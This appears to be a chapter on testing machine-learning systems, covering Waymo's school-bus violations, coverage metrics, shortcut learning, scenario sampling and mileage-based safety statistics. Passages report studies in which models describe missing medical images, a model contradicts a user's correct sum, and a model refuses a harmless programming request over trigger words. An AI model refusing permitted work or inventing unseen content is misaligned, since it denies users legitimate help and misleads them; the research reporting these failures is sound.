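Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, told Waymo on 20 November that there had been five more violations since the company's 5 November letter about the update. These five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are harder to explain this way. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for four hours in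 early December, and Waymo brought two cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," said Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation. By mid-January the district's total was 24.

Waymo described that day as a way to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Seven makes of bus are a good set of equivalence classes for what a school bus looks like. But a parking lot lacks most of the context of a real stop, such as oncoming traffic, overtaking cars and several lanes.

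An incident on 12 January 2026 had all of these. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m., a bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

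The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car at first did what the law requires. It remained uncertain whether the rule applied, and no wording of the rule can settle that from a camera image. This time a person gave the wrong answer, so the incident is poor evidence that learned software recognises buses worse than people do. It does show that the system's design let one remote worker's judgement decide the outcome, which a test of the driving software alone would not cover.

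### What the dispute over the correction can tell a tester

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. A recall query is a request for answers and does not establish that the correction failed.

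Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

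Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts Waymo's explanation of the original fault. The recall report describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon, but Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. If he is right, there was more than one fault, and correcting the one Waymo described might not have ended the violations. He also speculates that a move to more fully learned software may have made unusual cases harder to correct.

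The two sides also disagree about how the cars compare with people. Waymo said its cars did better than human drivers in these situations after the update, according to the Axios article *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin and gets 12 per cent, against roughly 1 per cent for human drivers. Neither claim includes how often each group met a stopped school bus, which we would need to know because a robotaxi that drives all day meets more of them than a commuter does.

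The district's police had a different complaint, which assistant chief Travis Pickford described to The Texas Tribune. About 98 per cent of drivers ticketed in the first school semester did not get a second ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket gives a human driver a reason to change, but the cars change only when Waymo's engineers alter the software.

The public record does not show how Waymo tested its software, so it does not establish that rule-derived testing failed. "Successful validation" could refer to a few scripted cases or to millions of simulated ones. Rule-derived tests might also have found the fault that Waymo described. Two sensible requirements, to wait for a school bus and to keep out of a bus's way, conflicted when the same bus triggered both, and testing pairs of requirements is meant to catch such conflicts. However, the tester would have needed a scene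 in which the new prediction software classified the car as being in the way, and neither requirement describes what such a scene looks like.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it had solved the problem. A car cannot reliably avoid a situation that it fails to recognise, but he notes that districts publish their bus stops and times, so the cars could have avoided those stops at those times. Waymo declined the district's request to stop driving during school runs.

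Waymo later took this approach with freeways, withdrawing its cars from them altogether after eleven incidents in which they entered closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which is another case where the rule is clear but the car has to recognise when it applies.

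### Measuring coverage inside the network

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem of choosing classes by looking inside the network. Code coverage is useful for ordinary software because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. It is useless for a network, whose code performs the same multiplications for every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs were enough to run all the code of every network they examined.

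They proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute. A neuron here is one of the small units whose outputs the network passes from layer to layer, and it counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold $t$:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

The same ten test inputs covered at most about a third of the neurons in any of the networks, so neuron coverage at least had room to increase.

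*DeepXplore* also describes a way to generate new tests. The method takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input step by step to try to make one network disagree with the others and activate a neuron that no test has covered. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new input. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way, including driving networks that steered towards a guard rail after a change in lighting. Training on the new inputs raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

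These results show that the search finds errors, but not that coverage is the reason, since the search also looks for disagreement directly. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) used natural images and found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed. They suggested that earlier successes came from searching for inputs that fool the network.

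In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether higher coverage improves a test set. They added a term that rewards higher coverage to existing methods for generating misleading images. The new test sets exposed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and skewed the network's answers towards a few categories.

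One reason may be that covering each neuron once is a weak criterion. A hundred neurons that are each on or off have about $10^{30}$ possible patterns, but in principle a single input that switches them all on gives full coverage. Also, unlike a line in the tax program, a neuron has no requirement attached to it, and the same neurons may be active whether the answer is right or wrong.

Researchers have since proposed stricter measures. Some count how many different levels of output each neuron reaches. Another adapts a criterion from aviation software, where testers must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang and colleagues repeated and extended an earlier comparison. They confirmed that methods guided by coverage exposed fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards a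 wrong answer.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more promising measure, based on how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. The measure rises with the diversity of a test set and has helped to find errors, but a diverse set can still leave out school buses. Wiesbrock (2026) judges that measures of this kind can point to systematic errors but do not show that a system is good enough for its purpose.

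### What rule-derived cases are still good for

Test cases derived from rules are still worth writing. If a car fails to stop for a school bus in clear daylight with its lights visible, it is not ready for the road, and no statistics are needed to show this. Such cases set a minimum standard. They need few resources to run, the expected result comes from the law, and a parent or a judge can understand what a failure means. Listing the classes also makes engineers notice what they have forgotten, such as the missing snow-covered signs that Jöckel and colleagues described.

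The cases are probably most useful for *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. Learned systems need this more than ordinary programs do, because retraining can change any answer. Suppose the old network gets 9,500 of 10,000 stored scenes right and the new one gets 9,600. The new network may have corrected 300 failures and introduced 200 new ones. If those 200 all involve school buses, engineers should not release the new network, despite its higher score.

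The Waymo fault was a regression in this sense. The feature for keeping clear of buses had existed for some time, and the faulty behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release. Running the old and new software on the same few hundred varied encounters with school buses might have shown the difference before the new software drove near children. A single scripted encounter probably would not have, since the fault appeared only in certain circumstances.

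Stored cases also become less useful over time, for the same reason that engineers collect new test images after retraining. Testers therefore need to keep some cases fixed to compare versions, and regularly replace others.

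## Why can a system pass a held-out test for the wrong reason?

In the tank legend that Dreyfus and Dreyfus told in 1992, researchers working for the army photographed a wood without tanks, then with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. They trained a network on some of the pictures, and it sorted the rest correctly as well. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on those. Someone finally noticed that all the original tank pictures had been taken in sunshine and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

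Like other held-out tests, the one in this story measured how well the network handled more pictures gathered in the same way as its training pictures. The test pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures. An accident that affects the whole collection is present in both the training and test pictures, so no way of dividing them would have exposed the mistake.

### Where the story came from

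The brothers were almost certainly right to call it a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay, collects many versions of the story, which differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American or Soviet, the sunny photos show either the tanks or the empty woods, and the events take place anywhere between the 1960s and the Gulf War. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, one roll of film had come out darker than the other, and the weather played no part. None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment.

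The story most likely began with a question at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in pictures. He suggested to the speaker that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. The essay links the talk, more tentatively, to research that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did for the US Army in the early 1960s. Kanal remembered that project as successful enough that the Army classified the final reports. Their processing also removed overall brightness from the photographs, so their system could hardly have made this mistake.

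The essay argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now brighten, darken and crop training pictures at random, which makes brightness a poor clue, and a network trained on a million photographs from many sources cannot rely on one day's weather. Real failures of this kind also tend to be partial. The essay cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier trained on one collection of photographs was 57 per cent accurate on that collection and 36 per cent accurate on another. That is a serious loss, but the classifier had still learned something about cars.

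### What counts as the same type?

Everyone agrees that a network should treat new inputs like training examples of the same type. The brothers used the story to ask what counts as the same type, a question that doesn't depend on whether the story is true. They compared this to intelligence-test puzzles about continuing a sequence. After 1, 2, 4, most people say 8, because each number is double the last. But 7 also fits, if the numbers increase by 1, then 2, then 3.

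A network that reports a tank in an empty, sunny wood has also continued its examples consistently. We call this a failure because we meant it to continue them differently, and the photographs alone do not determine which continuation is right.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink is a very good clue because it reflects a doctor's opinion, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history. A network that ignored the ink would therefore do worse on the held-out test. But a network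 meant to help with diagnosis will have to examine lesions that no doctor has marked yet.

*Underspecification* is the state in which training data and a held-out test leave many different behaviours equally well supported. Training then produces one of them for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the random weights it started from. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at this daily rate:

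$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early case counts determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. If it is 0.2, the counts fit both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. But the first pair implies that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the same time at the peak, and the second about 5 per cent.

Engineers can tell the two problems apart by training several networks on the same data. If the data reward a shortcut, all the networks should make the same mistake, and the engineers need different data. If the task is underspecified, the networks will make different mistakes, and a network without the fault may score just as well as the others. The tank story is mostly an example of the second problem, because the tanks and the sunshine both sort the photographs perfectly, so a network could have learned to find tanks and got the same test score.

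### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues checked in 2020 whether this happens in practice. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices during training. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, which had first learned from 300 million other photographs.

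They then ran *stress tests*, which use hard, altered or unusual inputs to expose weaknesses. Some used damaged copies of the ImageNet test pictures. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
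|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 smaller networks scored almost the same on the ordinary test. On pixelated pictures, the spread between their scores was more than twenty times larger, which for 50 networks usually puts the best and the worst about ten points apart. A network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures, so an engineer who had trained one network and seen it score 75.9 per cent on the ordinary test would not have known whether it would handle pixelated pictures well or badly.

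Two ResNet50 networks also gave different answers to 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures on average, and to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures. This comparison overstates the effect a little, because ObjectNet covers only some of the categories, and the networks already disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary pictures from those categories. The networks also got only a quarter of ObjectNet right, so many disagreements must have been between two wrong answers. The pixelated pictures are better evidence that something important was left to chance.

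In a medical example closer to real use, the researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The networks again differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. There were fewer pictures from the new camera, but that could not easily explain the whole difference. For two of the networks, confidence matched accuracy almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but markedly better for one than the other on the new camera. A clinic with the new camera would have had little basis in the standard test results for choosing between them.

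Chance can also determine how much a network relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The researchers then gave each version sentences whose wording settled the answer, and measured how closely its preference for "he" or "she" followed the actual share of women in an occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions.

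If several behaviours score equally well on a test, engineers can train a system towards the one they want. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained two kinds of model on the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The models predicted quite different relationships between cancer stage and survival, and both at some point predicted higher survival for more advanced cancer. Clinicians expect survival to fall as cancer advances when everything else is equal. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should affect survival in only one direction and built the answers into the training of one kind of model, which performed as well as before.

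This is the kind of partial specification that Salay and Czarnecki recommend, and here it did not reduce accuracy. However, it depends on the clinicians being right. A model that contradicts them might have picked up a fault in the records or a fact they had missed, and the held-out score does not show which.

### Medical questions answered without the image

The networks in the 2020 experiments are old now, and current models can answer questions about text and images together. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six such models on published medical quizzes that pair a short case description with a scan or photograph. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 80.9 per cent of the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly, and still got 67.6 per cent right without the images. On questions from the medical journal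 *JAMA*, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent.

Many of those questions can be answered from the text alone, so the researchers selected 175 that clinicians agreed needed the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the image and 37.7 per cent without it. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4 per cent without the image because it mostly refused to answer, as we would want a doctor to do.

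When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to exactly 20 per cent without the image and rose to 90.9 per cent with it. So the model's guesses without the image had depended on the original options. It may have learned which diagnoses usually appear together in such quizzes, or these questions may have been in its training data, since many are online.

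It is a mistake to count guesses that beat chance as skill at reading scans. The guessing itself is not a fault, because the prompt told the models to reply only with an option, and a doctor forced to guess would also pick a common disease. The results also show that GPT-5 used the images, since they added almost 29 points to its score. In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped 40 images for ones that made a different option correct, and accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. GPT-5 must have followed the new image about half the time, because a model that ignored the images would have kept giving its old answers, which were now all wrong. Gu and colleagues instead treat the drop as a sign of brittleness.

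In *Mirage*, the closest modern counterpart to the tank story, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on a large public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The original model was released a year before the questions were, so it is unlikely to have seen them earlier. The trained model achieved these results using only patterns in how people had written the questions and answers.

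The same study gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six widely used tests without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy. They also often described the missing picture in detail, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of several non-existent medical images, serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common answers. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model's answer may look no different from one based on the photograph.

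Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three tests, and GPT-5.1's score on one of them, which covers microscope images, fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. The lower score understates how well the model can use images, because the method also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck and leaves those whose wording points to a wrong answer. That is probably why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options. The researchers say that the remaining questions are suitable only for comparing the models they used, and they do not claim that models never use images.

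### Why training does not prevent it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain how a model can train successfully while hardly using its images. Let $L_{\text{text}}$ be the lowest loss that a model can reach if it ignores the image, and $L_{\text{best}}$ the lowest that any model can reach. Then:

$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

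The right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "yes" 95 per cent likely and the image settles the answer, using the image reduces the loss by only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the wording gave no clue. Collecting more questions of the same kind does not change this reduction. Even a small reduction favours using the image, so the formula explains why training only weakly favours it, but not why a model would never use it.

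Training sets also rarely include questions with a missing or wrong image, so training doesn't penalise a model for answering them. Ahmed and colleagues paired each question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field, and trained models to decline the last three. Across ten openly available models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Mirages about blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved a wrong image from the same field.

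The drawback was that the models sometimes declined to answer about a perfectly good image. The researchers trained one model four times, changing only the random seed, and its rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent. This variation is a 2026 example of what D'Amour and colleagues had found.

Models that work only with text pick up shortcuts too. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said no and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. The model had the sum right, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher".

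Murray and colleagues trace such habits to the last stage of training, when developers combine many separate sets of examples. A set of refusals shows a model that it should sometimes refuse, but rarely shows exactly where refusing should stop. If the refusals share a style or vocabulary, the model may learn to respond to that instead. The researchers could confirm this only for Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its training data, and they often found the responsible pattern there. They discovered the failures with an automated search for bad behaviour, so their results do not show how common such failures are. The failures usually persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, however, so they were not flukes.

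### Has scale reduced the problem?

Larger models trained on more data do better on most stress tests, and BiT's results in the table are an early example. But BiT's 30 versions all shared the same early training, which left them less room to differ, and their results on pictures with altered contrast still varied more than ResNet50's.

More data seems to help more reliably than a bigger model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images with descriptions. In one test, models classify a car as a town type or a country type. The car is pasted into a scene where both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may suggest the wrong answer. The study scored each model on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst.

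Model size correlated strongly with ordinary ImageNet accuracy (0.68, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly) but not with the score on these cars (0.05). The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with the score on the cars. Models trained on one carefully filtered set averaged 78.7 per cent on the cars, compared with 54.1 per cent for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size, although the models also differed in other ways. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1 and 83.0 per cent scored 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on the cars. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion weights, so the results may not hold for today's leading chatbots, which are much larger.

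There is good evidence of progress on tests where a model must use the images to beat chance. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two brain scans of the same person, made with different kinds of scanner, were correctly lined up. The question is always worded the same way and half the pairs are misaligned, so a model that ignores the images can expect only 50 per cent. In the hardest version, with one aligned and one misaligned pair as examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 54.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 87.5 per cent, and 97.1 per cent when the researchers displayed the scans differently.

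The test is small, with 104 pairs from 29 people, but a gap of more than 30 points is too large to be luck. The result also counts against the Dreyfus brothers' view that a network must share the brain's size, structure and socialisation to generalise as people do. GPT-6 Astra succeeded with two examples and no special training for this task.

Callaghan and colleagues also trained two smaller models specifically for the hardest version. These could match or beat the large models on it, but did much worse when the researchers changed the type of scan or how they displayed it. A held-out test on the original task would not have revealed the difference.

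## How much can a representative sample of scenarios prove?

A held-out test measures how well a system does on new examples gathered in the same way as its training data. Someone deciding whether to put a car on the road wants to know how often it will fail there. *Scenario sampling* estimates that failure rate directly. Testers work out how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, draw test cases at random in those proportions, and use the share that the system fails as the estimate.

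The frequencies make up the *operational profile*. A car's operational design domain might include rain, and the profile adds that it rains on, say, 8 per cent of trips. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure rate per scenario in these terms. In its simplest form, the definition is:

$$\theta = \sum_x Op(x)\, f(x)$$

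The sum runs over all scenarios $x$. $Op(x)$ is the share of real use that consists of $x$, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails in $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Frequent scenarios therefore count for more than rare ones. Testers can't infer $\theta$ from a high coverage score, because coverage measures which scenarios they have tried, not how often those scenarios occur in real use.

For the same reason, finding more faults does not always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers who look for difficult scenarios might fix many such faults and hardly change $\theta$. Random scenarios tend to expose the faults that users will meet.

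Wiesbrock's cats and dogs show how to correct a sample with the wrong proportions. The two testers got different scores because one used mostly cats and the other mostly dogs. Either could have scored the two animals separately and weighted the results by their true shares in Germany:

$$\tfrac{4}{7} \times 95 + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 85 = 90.7$$

However, weighting makes the result less precise. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs has only 100 pictures to estimate accuracy on dogs, which make up three-sevenths of real use. After weighting, the 1,000 pictures give an estimate about as precise as 340 drawn at random would.

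A detector can also meet a requirement on average but fail it for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a rule that a train's detector may fail to detect at most one person in $10^8$. A detector that misses one light-skinned person in $10^{10}$ and two dark-skinned people in $10^8$ roughly meets this rule on average if the two groups are equally large. To show that a detector meets the rule for each group, testers need a separate sample of each, as large as the original one.

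### Building a profile from parts

Two numbers are enough to describe cats and dogs, but a train that must detect obstacles on the track meets far more combinations than anyone could count separately. Wiesbrock proposes building the profile from smaller pieces, in what he calls a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology is an organised list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations, and his extension adds how often they occur.

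Engineers begin by listing what the train may meet, such as weather, signals, crossing roads and stations. They divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. Choosing one class for every property gives an abstract test case.

Next, they look up how often each class occurs, ignoring the others. Weather services publish how often it rains or is foggy, and each season is a quarter of the year. Wind speeds in Germany follow a known statistical curve, so a formula can replace a table.

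The engineers then describe which properties go together. Some links are strict, such as the rule that it does not snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as temperature usually peaking around midday, or high-speed lines having gentler bends than urban ones. For a tendency, the engineers specify a rough curve and how much scatter to allow around it.

An algorithm combines all this into one set of frequencies that matches the links as closely as possible without changing how often each property occurs. Suppose it snows 5 per cent of the time and is cold 25 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, 3.75 per cent of the test scenes would have snow in warm weather. The algorithm moves all the snow into the cold scenes, a fifth of which then have snow, and the totals remain 5 and 25 per cent.

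Finally, a program draws abstract cases with these frequencies and fills in the details. If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, the program might choose 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the case into images for the detector.

The frequencies may not need to be very accurate. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes an experiment with a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, such as age. The developer put its accuracy at about 95.5 per cent. Test sets that gave all the classes equal weight, much as combinatorial selection does, produced clearly different figures. Test sets that matched the frequency of each attribute came much closer to the developer's figure. It made little difference whether those frequencies came from the picture collection or from the researchers' own estimates, based on web statistics and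 experience. Modelling the links between attributes brought the results closer still.

This is encouraging for testers who have only rough statistics, but it gives little evidence of accuracy on a real street. The researchers took all their test pictures from the network's training data and judged each method by how well it reproduced the developer's own figure. The experiment therefore shows that rough frequencies can recover that figure, but it doesn't show whether the figure is right. Wiesbrock's 2026 report leaves a detailed comparison with conventional methods on a concrete AI system for future work.

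### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of scenarios. The chance that it passes $n$ independent random tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want to exclude a failure rate of $p$ or more at 95 per cent confidence choose $n$ so that:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p = 0.001$ takes 2,995 tests without a failure. The number of tests is roughly 3 divided by $p$, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many. The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate of 0.001 or more would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that the system is safe with 95 per cent probability.

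If the testers allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

For $p = 0.001$, the number of tests rises to about 4,740. The testers must choose between the two plans before they start. If they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and only then extend the run to 4,740, a system with a failure rate of 0.001 has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises to about 7.6 per cent.

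Allowing no failures also means that good systems are often rejected. A system that fails once in 2,000 scenarios, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Wiesbrock gives a formula for limiting both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. To give this system an 80 per cent chance of being accepted while keeping the chance for a bad one to 5 per cent, testers need about 20,000 tests and must allow about a dozen failures.

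### Counting miles

The same arithmetic became well known in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They treated each mile as a test. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

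If deaths do occur, the testers need more miles. The table gives the requirements for deaths and for more common events, all at 95 per cent confidence. The mileage in the last row is also enough to give the cars an 80 per cent chance of passing if they really are 20 per cent better.

| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
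| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on an engineering mailing list, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in less than six months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but members of the public in those cars would be taking part in the test.

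In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) pointed out that the inference assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The miles must also be typical, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a company could instead collect easy miles on empty roads. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, uses the same formula to set a test distance. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the formula is valid only if the routes sufficiently cover the hazardous scenarios, including those nobody knows about yet.

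### What earlier evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Engineers usually know more, for instance because they have checked an emergency braking system that does not depend on machine learning. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and then update the prior with the test results.

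A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed. When there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the details that the assessor made up. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable answer.

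If there are no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the engineers' goal $\epsilon$, or its failure rate is just above the limit $p$ that the test is meant to establish. If $\theta_0$ is the assessor's initial confidence in the goal, the confidence after $n$ miles without a death is:

$$C = \frac{\theta_0(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta_0(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta_0)(1-p)^n}$$

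With a strong prior of $\theta_0 = 0.9$, 69 million miles are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. With $\theta_0 = 0.1$, it takes 476 million. The strong prior requires fewer miles because it already puts the odds at 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95 per cent confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

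Most of the assurance in the first case therefore comes from the prior, and 90 per cent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before it has driven on a road. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar verified systems later turned out to be sound. This is reasonable for a system that stops the car in front of any obstacle, but less convincing when safety depends on recognising something, such as flashing lights on a school bus.

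The method also becomes much stricter after failures. In an example with 43 deaths, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely supported a particular claim after 6.4 billion miles. The conservative method required 79 billion miles for the same claim, even with 90 per cent initial confidence that the system had met the engineers' goal.

### What a software update does to the count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strict view that changing one line of the planning software resets the count of test miles to zero, because the change may have introduced a new fault. For their target, a thousand times safer than human drivers, each change would require about 30 billion miles of new driving. This would make road testing useless for software that changes every few weeks.

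Conservative Bayesian inference allows some of the old version's miles to count towards the new one, but the assessor has to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles the new version needs after the old one has completed its 69 million miles. It needs none if the assessor is certain, about 19 million at 99 per cent confidence, and about 170 million at 80 per cent.

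The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start. The assessor's 90 per cent confidence in the engineers' goal applies directly only to the old version, and the link to the new one is weak. The small doubt in the 99 per cent case also adds many miles of testing, because miles driven by the old version cannot remove it. A very long perfect record for the old version can even increase the number of new miles needed, since the main remaining worry is then that the old version was excellent and the new one is worse.

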